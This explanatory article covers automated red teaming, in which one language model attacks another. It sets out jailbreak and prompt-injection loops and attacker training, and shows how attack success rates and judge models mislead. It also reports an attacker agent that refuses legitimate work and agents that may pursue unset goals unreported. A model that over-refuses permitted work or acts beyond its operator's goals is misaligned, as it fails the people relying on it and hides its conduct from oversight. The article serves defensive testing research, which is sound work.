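# Using language models to attack-test other language models: trust, dual-use risk and access

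## How one language model is used to test another

Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it, for the purposes of its owner or a regulator, so that someone can fix the flaws. In artificial intelligence, the system is often a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to what people type, or a product built on such a model. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions for self-harm, and red teamers try to get past the refusals. Since about 2022, they have increasingly used a second language model to write the attacks. This makes testing faster and cheaper, but it is less clear how far anyone can rely on the results, what happens when a program that produces attacks becomes widely available, and who should have one.

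### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the formal use of the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security later adopted both names. A professional red team breaks into a company's network at the company's request, much as a real intruder would, and then reports how it got in.

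The meaning of "red-teaming" shifted when AI developers borrowed the word. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave by typing to them. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that such exercises are more like stress-testing than an intrusion and leave out older security concerns such as theft of the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises a narrow focus on technical flaws in models.

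The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since rescinded, used the same words. Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves open which flaws count, who should take part and what should be done with the findings. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from a developer's statement that it has red-teamed a model until the developer also describes the test.

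### The loop

An automated test has three roles. The attacker model writes and adapts attacks, the target model is the one under test, and the judge model decides whether an attack succeeded. A full test runs like this:

1. A person sets a goal, which is a description of something the target model should not do, such as writing a fraudulent email in the name of a bank.
2. The attacker model writes an attempt to bring that behaviour about.
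3. The target model answers.
4. The judge model compares the answer with the goal and gives it a score.
5. The attacker model reads the answer and the score and writes a revised attempt, and the cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

The attacker model only sends text to the target and reads the replies, as any customer could. It doesn't need access to the target's inner workings, so the method also works on commercial products. The judge may be a small classifier trained to recognise one kind of harmful text, or a general language model with written instructions. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a jury of several models and measures how much they agree, to guard against the errors that any single judge model makes.

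The revising step matters a good deal. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing AI agents in simulated workplaces, includes an attacker that improves its attempts over several rounds. In simulated software for managing customer relations, its success rate was about 37% after the first round, passed 85% within three and came close to 100% after ten. The rate seems to be the share of test cases in which any attack so far has worked. If so, some of the rise would come from making more attempts, even if the attacker learned nothing between them.

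Most of the attacks in this literature fall into two classes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training is meant to prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which diverts the model from its user's task. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), another NIST document, calls hiding instructions in such material "indirect prompt injection" in its glossary and uses "prompt injection" for a wider class of attacks.

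### Four arrangements

Some tools called automated red teaming run only part of the loop. The simplest is a scanner, which sends a library of stored attacks to the target one after another and checks the replies. NVIDIA's open-source program garak is broadly of this type. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes it as a vulnerability scanner that an operator configures and runs from the command line. A scan with stored attacks is quick and easy to repeat, but it does not adapt to the target's replies.

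An operator can also use an ordinary chat model as the attacker by stating the goal, asking for attempts and passing back the target's replies. This requires no extra training and little preparation, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks.

In a third arrangement, developers train a model specifically to attack, generally by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for the good ones and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attempt to train an attacker of this kind that will pursue any goal an operator puts into words, including goals absent from its training. For each goal, another language model writes a marking scheme, which a judge model uses to decide the reward. In one version of the experiment, the target model also served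 as the judge.

In the fourth arrangement, an agent (a language model that can run software and decide its own next step) chooses from a set of attack tools. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a written document of which tools to try first and which strategies have worked, and revises it with experience. In every setting its developers tried, the agent did better than the best single tool in its set. The document also remained useful when given to a different attacker model. This is convenient for testers, but it also means that anyone can copy what the agent has learned as a text file.

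One arrangement can use another, as when an agent runs a scanner or directs an ordinary model to attack. All of them are attack generators, meaning reusable sources of attacks. A stored set of attacks also counts as one.

### From 2022 to the agents of 2026

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set the pattern for most later work. The team, largely at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to know when a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would say something offensive. They used the same underlying model to write opening questions, put these to the chatbot, and had a smaller classifier flag offensive replies. The model wrote half a million distinct questions without being trained as an attacker. The classifier flagged replies to 18,444 of them, an attack success rate of 3.7% of attempts. Even this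 low rate produced many examples because each attempt took so little effort.

The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions from that version contained the same word. The attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept producing it, so the higher rate largely reflected a single weakness. The training included a penalty for departing from the attacker's original way of writing. Weakening the penalty made the attacks succeed more often but also made them more alike. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

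About 36% of the human testers' questions were offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% for the trained attacker models and 2.3% for the untrained one. Perez and colleagues took this difference as a sign that people and models find different failures, and recommended using models to complement manual testing. They also used the method to test for other harms, and found that the chatbot recited private training data and gave out real telephone numbers as its own contact details.

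Their attacker got feedback only through examples or training, and did not read the chatbot's answer and try again. Dheekonda and colleagues credit a 2023 method by Chao and colleagues with having the attacker use the chatbot's replies to refine its attempts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in 2024 that automated red teamers still tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that failed. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study from the company, addressed this by rewarding attacks that both succeeded and differed from the attacker's earlier ones. By 2026 several group had built agents that choose among these methods and write the code to run them.

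### Why developers automate

Human testing is expensive. Feffer and colleagues also found, in a review of six red-teaming exercises, that testers short of time kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, which could leave the harder ones untested. When language models do the attacking, the limits are computing power and the number of prompts. A model can also keep returning to what works easily, as the repeated word in the 2022 experiment shows, but it can at least go on to produce another half a million attempts.

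Developers can store an automated testing procedure and run it on a schedule against each new version of a model to check whether earlier attacks still work. A panel of human experts is hard to reassemble and will not ask the same questions again. Language models usually answer with some randomness, however, so repeating the automated procedure may not give the same result. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a mixed approach, in which the company turns human testers' findings into automated tests for later models.

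A developer can make a model more resistant by training it on attacks paired with the responses it should have given, but this takes far more attacks than testing does, and they must be varied. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an attacker model of the same name for internal use, argues that human exercises yield valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity that such training requires. OpenAI has also retrained the agent in its Atlas web browser after automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections. When an attacker model's output is used for training, the target may remain vulnerable to the kinds of attack that the attacker fails to produce.

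### One run in figures

In May 2026 Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode published a test of Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. The operator described the aims in plain language and wrote no code. Some of the 68 goals concerned harmful content and others unfair bias. An agent chose three methods of searching for a successful attack and five ways of handling the wording, including leaving it unchanged. It then wrote the scripts, ran them and compiled the report. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, served as both attacker and judge.

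The run took about three hours and comprised 674 attacks. Each attack was a whole search, averaging between 11 and 12 trials, for a total of 7,727 trials. The headline attack success rate of 85% matches the share of attacks that the software recorded as findings (573 of 674). It is not a share of the 68 goals or of the individual trials.

The definition of a finding makes a large difference. The judge scored each attack from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 was enough to count as a finding.

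| Severity of the finding | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | 232 |
| High | 141 |
| Medium | 48 |
| Low (scores from 0.3 to below 0.5) | 152 |
| No finding (by subtraction) | 101 |

The paper also sorts the same 674 attacks by outcome, into 401 jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. Jailbreaks and partial compliance together make 421, so at least 152 of the 573 findings, exactly the number rated low-severity, must be attacks that the paper elsewhere lists as refusals. The attacks fully jailbroke Llama Scout 59.5% of the time, or 62.5% with partial compliance included. These are still bad results, but the 85% figure is not the share of attacks in which the model gave way. The rates for the three search methods, 96%, 100% and 100%, cannot average out at 85% either, so they must be based on some other count, perhaps of goals.

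Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent may misread what the operator wants or choose a poor strategy. Judge models share the biases and failings of the models they assess, and human review reduces this problem but does not remove it. No fixed catalogue of attacks is complete. The three hours covered only a small selection of methods and harms, and the authors expect a full assessment to take days. They did not compare the agent's choices with those of expert testers. Their claim that such work used to take weeks rests on experience, not a timed comparison, and comes from the company whose platform the agent uses.

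Help Net Security's independent report, *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Dheekonda told the outlet that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model mistakes the operator's aim for a harmful one, which is why a Moonshot model was chosen as attacker and judge. He also said that skilled people still do better at attacks that need long planning or a close reading of context, and at kinds of attack with few precedents.

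### Three questions about trust

Fixing one of these limits may do nothing for the others. The accuracy of the scores depends on the judge model and on what the tester decided to count. Dreadnode's findings include 152 refusals because of how findings were counted, and a better attacker would not change that. Finding the failures that matter also depends on the search. Even with a perfect judge, the attacker that asked 78% of its questions around one word would have missed any failures elsewhere, so a result showing no failures would have been weak evidence that the tested model had none.

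The tester may also not do what it was asked. This is hardly a concern with a scanner, which can only send what is in its library, but it is a pressing one with an agent that chooses its own tools and writes its own code. Such an agent may decline part of the job, as Dreadnode's sometimes does, or pursue a goal its operator did not set, and its final report may not show that it did either.

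## What an attack success rate measures

Studies of automated red teaming usually sum up their results in an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of chances to succeed. If a tester pursues n goals, and the judge's verdict on goal i is Jᵢ (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), then in the simplest case:

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The formula leaves the tester to decide whether to count attempts or goals, how many tries to allow for each goal, what counts as harm, and how high an answer must score to be recorded as a 1. Two testers who choose differently can run the same attacks on the same model and publish very different rates.

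### Attempts, goals and repeated tries

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten goals, and six of the goals succeed exactly once. The rate is 6% of attempts but 60% of goals. The 3.7% that Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 was a share of attempts. Published rates for jailbreaks are generally shares of goals, despite the name, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. They distinguish several versions:

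| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of goals that succeed on a single answer |
| Any of K tries | Share of goals for which at least one of K answers succeeds |
| Any of several attacks | Share of goals for which at least one attack in a set succeeds |
| Best single attack | Success rate, over all goals, of whichever attack in the set does best |

Different papers use the label "top-1" for different rows of this table. It also matters whether the tester tuned the attacks on the goals that the rate covers or on separate ones.

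The number of tries has a particularly large effect. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22% for 25 tries, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392, although the model is equally vulnerable in each case.

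In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method generated 392 answers for each goal and selected the most promising one, while the established method generated only one. The new method may still be better, but these two success rates aren't enough to show that it is.

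Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain repetition. They put 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its answers set to vary widely, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each. Its best method reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams did not use identical judges. Anyone who reports an any-of-K rate for a new method ought to show that it beats repetition, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The same baseline would show how much of the rise over ten rounds in DTap's customer-relations tests came from better attacks.

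The formula holds only if every goal has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Two models, A and B, could both have a one-shot attack success rate of 20%. Attacks on model A have a 20% chance of success on every goal, while attacks on model B always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. After 49 tries at each goal, the any-of-K rate is almost 100% for model A and still 20% for model B. A developer therefore can't tell from a one-shot rate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

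Real systems fall between these extremes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes prompt injections against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% on one try and 80% after 25. If every task had had a 57% chance on each try, the rate after 25 tries would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The average also gave equal weight to sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. CAISI argues that a rate over many tries is more realistic where an attacker can easily try again. For a product that locks users out after one or two failed attacks, the rate for a single try may be closer to the real risk.

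### What counts as a success

Someone also has to decide which answers are harmful, and few red-teaming papers explain how this was done. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 such papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none at all. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on their evaluator to determine what was harmful. An evaluator here is any automatic method of scoring answers, including judge models and lists of refusal phrases.

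Evaluators differ partly because "success" can mean either that the model did what it was asked or that its answer could hurt someone. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model asked for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while another classifier and one of the judge models did not count it as a success. Checking for a list of refusal phrases would not measure harm at all, since any answer without one of the phrases counts as a success.

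For their own experiment, Wan and colleagues defined success according to the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer that agrees and gives steps counts as a success even if the steps would not work. An answer that agrees to explain bomb-making but then gives a recipe for sauce does not count. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes do not count. Other people might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

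### Eight evaluators on the same answers

Wan and colleagues then kept the answers the same and changed only the evaluator. They put 520 harmful requests to two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks. One attack adds specially chosen text to the request and the other alters the model itself. This produced 2,080 answers. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 from the added-text attack and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%.

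The table gives each evaluator's totals for those 1,040 answers. The numbers of correct flags follow from the study's counts of misses and false alarms, with the human labels taken as correct.

| Evaluator | Flagged | Correct flags | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 58 | 13 | 35 |
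| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 65 | 41 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 39 | 9 |

OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 answers, a rate of 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%. Only 13 of those flags were correct. The classifier also missed 35 of the 48 real successes, and its 45 false alarms largely offset these misses in the total. GPT-4o, using the scale of 1 to 5, matched the human total of 48 exactly, even though a third of its flags were wrong. A developer who used either set of flags to decide what to fix would spend time on answers that needed no fixing and overlook some that did.

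Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The moderation classifier agreed with the human labels on 92% of the answers, but an evaluator that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%, because successful attacks were rare.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a success. GPT-4o's scores on the scale of 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% when the cutoff was 3, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Some published studies count only a 5. On the scale of 0 to 10, moving the cutoff made little difference because most scores were near the two ends. In Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, a low cutoff raised the headline success rate.

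Two of the evaluators gave opposite results for which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%, and the other six evaluators put the models within a percentage point of each other. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the moderation classifier's gap was statistically significant and the HarmBench classifier's was not.

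Both gaps have fairly ordinary explanations. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation classifier scored each answer without the request and flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labels did not count. Apparently 32 of these were refusals, many of which mentioned the bombs or weapons the model was refusing to help with. The moderation classifier also had no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the successes it missed.

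The study was small, and one person did all the labelling, using a rule she wrote after a pilot. She could not always check whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues treat her labels as one explicit reference point, not as the truth. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, the judge model was always GPT-4o, and all the requests were in English and came from one dataset. The study is good evidence that the choice of evaluator can change a result, but not good evidence of how often this happens in tests of current systems.

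### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft note that someone who reports a lower attack success rate for model A than for model B usually means that model A is safer, not just that it did better in one set of trials. The rate is then an estimate of the probability that an attack will succeed for a stated kind of goal, under stated conditions and by a stated criterion. Two rates support the conclusion if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a sound estimate of its own probability, which they call measurement validity.

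They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. It would be a mistake to compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients took part. Comparing a success rate that counts any success in 392 attempts with one that allows a single attempt is the same kind of mistake, and a larger sample or a significance test would not fix it.

An attack success rate can be misleading because of the requests used in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests from an earlier study that were supposed to breach AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two would not breach it. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category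 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of the successes it counted were harmless answers to harmless questions.

Validity can also fail because of the judge. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On single tries, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

h × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for system A, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for system B. These error rates follow from the published totals. The reported rates are then 46% for system A and 60% for system B, a 14-point difference even though the systems are equally vulnerable.

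Something like this seems to happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The study also reports that both kinds of judge often scored safe answers from an older model, Claude 2.1, as harmful because they misread how it avoided harmful requests.

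None of this matters much when a test is meant to find examples. One confirmed case of a model explaining how to build a weapon is worth fixing whatever the attack success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their argument.

### False alarms add up

Repeated tries give an attacker more chances to succeed, but they also make it more likely that the judge will flag a harmless answer as harmful. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time. With 100 answers per goal, the attack would be reported as successful on about 63% of goals (1 − 0.99^100).

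*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but the human labelers agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. Their standard was lenient, counting both partial compliance and instructions that would fail in practice as harmful. One of the attacks can draw up to 10,000 answers for a single request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct.

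That correction is rough, because a goal with several flagged answers is more likely to include a real success than a goal with only one. The researchers therefore advise testers to collect several flagged answers for each goal rather than stop at the first.

They also tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This somewhat overstates how often judges err, because people labelled only answers that one judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to score. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight evaluators agreed in rejecting 918 of the 1,040 answers. Judges are much more accurate over a whole test than on its doubtful cases, but when few attacks succeed, the doubtful cases largely determine the success rate.

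### Why more judges help less than expected

Taking a majority vote among several judges works well for removing these errors if the judges make their mistakes independently, but language models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

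effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best single model clearly beat the panel. A tester needs human labels to find out which model is best, however. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, as the two models in each of the three most closely correlated pairs came from different companies.

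Kohli's tasks did not involve judging harm. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer, using a safety dataset in which judges choose between two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

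Combining five weaker open-weight models with six leading ones raised the effective number to 3.1, because the two groups made different mistakes. But more independence does not always improve accuracy. On a general dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven models.

Correlated errors also make differences look more certain than they are. If three judges score 100 answers, their 300 votes amount to fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as independent, with ten judges, produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where an analysis by item did not.

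The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* show that models judging attacks tend to make the same mistakes. When three of the judges misjudged an answer, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time, well below chance. High agreement within a jury of models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems.

### What an imperfect judge can still show

Even so, automated scoring is defensible. An inaccurate judge can still rank attacks or models that differ greatly, and people can check a sample of its verdicts to correct the rest.

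The argument about ranking is right in many cases. If the judge has the same error rates for two systems, the formula above makes the reported gap (h − f) times the true gap. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, as long as the judge flags successes more often than failures. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight evaluators rated the attack that alters the model above the attack that adds text, by between 58 and 91 points. Even OpenAI's moderation classifier, with its 13 correct flags out of 58, ranked the two attacks correctly.

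But the judge's error rates may differ between the two systems, and then the gap has to be quite large for the ranking to be reliable. With the error rates in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, system A's true attack success rate would have to exceed system B's by more than 23 points before its measured rate was also higher. Many published comparisons rely on smaller gaps. The reversal between Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet involved gaps of 16 and 28 points in opposite directions, so a double-digit lead under one judge is not enough to settle a ranking.

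Human checks can repair much of the error, though they take more work than the reply suggests. A person who labels a sample can estimate h and f and solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

The sample must include answers that the judge did not flag. Reading the 58 answers flagged by the moderation classifier would reveal its 45 false alarms but none of the 35 successes it missed, which were among the 982 unflagged answers. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would contain only three or four misses, so estimating misses takes much more reading than estimating false alarms.

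The sample must also come from the attack and model being measured. On the added-text attack, the moderation classifier flagged 27% of successes and wrongly flagged 4.5% of failures. With those error rates, it would be expected to flag at most 27% of answers under any attack, but it flagged about 66% when the attack altered the model. Its error rates must have changed, so a correction based on answers from the added-text attack would have been useless for the attack that altered the model.

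The amount of human labour a judge can save may also be limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model under test. This condition probably holds for many tests of the newest models.

A tester can still use people's time well by sending them the answers on which judges disagree. Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. This approach would not catch errors that all the judges share, so people also need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

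## What an attacker model finds and what it misses

An attacker model's failure to break a target would show that the target is safe if the attacker model were as able as real attackers, its attempts resembled theirs, the target behaved in the test as it does in use, and the tester would notice any success. Judge errors can hide successes, as the previous section explains, and the other conditions can fail even with a perfect judge.

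### What a clean result proves

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 1,000 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce no successes in fewer than one in twenty such runs. A rate just under 0.3% is still possible, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have almost a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If the judge catches only half of all successes, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

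The attempts must also be independent. If 1,000 attempts are variations on 20 ideas, and each idea works either every time or never, the tester has only 20 independent results and the limit rises to 14%.

Even then, the limit covers only the kind of attack this attacker model produces. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model directly against GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026. They gave it ten tries at each of 560 prompt injection test cases, and it never succeeded. If those 5,600 attempts were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 1 in 1,900. They then started again with the same small model and trained it on a series of progressively harder targets before Terra. Against the same version of Terra, it then succeeded on 18.3% of attempts, and on 45.0% of test cases within ten tries.

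The direct training had failed because reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with unsuccessful ones, so an attacker model learns nothing when every attempt fails. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, had the same problem when its researchers tried to train an attacker against their own system. They did not count this failure in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

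### When the target is stronger than the tester

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how an attacker model's general ability affects its success. They trained the attacker models to stop refusing, then ran four jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, allowing up to 25 tries at each harmful request. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, and found that attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores.

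For any one target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve. It was high when the attacker was well ahead of the target, fell steeply as the target drew level and overtook it, and flattened out near zero. For the median target, the curve is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. According to the formula, it would succeed on about 51% of requests against a target that scored 50%, 31% against a target that scored the same as itself, and 7% against one that scored 82%.

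Four of the 29 targets, all from Meta, were much harder to break than their scores predicted. These were three Llama 2 models and the smaller of the first Llama 3 models. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models were about as hard to break as their scores predicted. A developer can therefore make a model far more resistant than its general ability would suggest, at least against these four methods.

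The models in the study are now old. The attackers were open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest targets, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in the first half of 2025. The newest targets all scored higher on the exam than every attacker, so the study has no results for evenly matched leading models. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a model trained specially to attack might do much better than expected from its exam score, as Yin and colleagues' small model later did.

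Still, the curve means that a weak attacker model will usually fail against a strong target, whether or not a stronger attacker would succeed. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe.

Newer evidence points the same way. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested four Gemini models as both attackers and targets. In each of 100 simulated tasks, 16 copies of the attacker model shared notes while searching for a prompt injection that would make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of tasks in which the target resisted the first 150 tries.

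| Attacker model | Gemini 3.8 Flash as target | Gemini 4 Argon as target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 87% |

A tester with only the three Flash models would have found nothing wrong with Argon. In a separate analysis in the same report, Argon's resistance to 3.8 Flash was 99.1%. With Argon as the attacker, 13 of the 100 tasks failed within 150 tries and 34 within the full budget of 320. These figures don't directly measure real harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless tool uses as the attacker's goals so that the target's caution about dangerous actions would not affect the result, and they switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model.

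However, a model's general ability does not fully predict how well it attacks or resists attacks. The 3.6 and 3.7 Flash models were equally good attackers on average across seven targets. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that prompt injections succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). This may be partly because a weaker model is less able to carry out the injected instruction.

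A company that tests with its own best model could be ahead of most outsiders for a while. When Kurakin and colleagues used three leading open-weight models as attackers, Argon resisted between 96.7% and 100% of the time across 150 tries. The company's advantage lasts only until outsiders get better models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing products whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

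### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is an attempt to build a tester at least as strong as its targets. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker model and several target models learn by competing with each other. Each round of training combines an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a web search, with a malicious goal, such as copying out private data. GPT-Red may change one part of the material the target reads, and it can test and revise its attack before submitting a final version.

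GPT-Red earns no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise, it earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so a target that refused everything would not do well.

GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks because its targets keep improving. In early experiments with only one target, attacker models tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of targets. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and the company describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

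OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on its own replica of a public prompt injection contest from late 2025. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

The special training explains only part of this large gap. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trying it out, and did much better once it could test its attacks on the target. The contest also set the scenarios and goals in advance, so attackers did not have to think up new ones. OpenAI says people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

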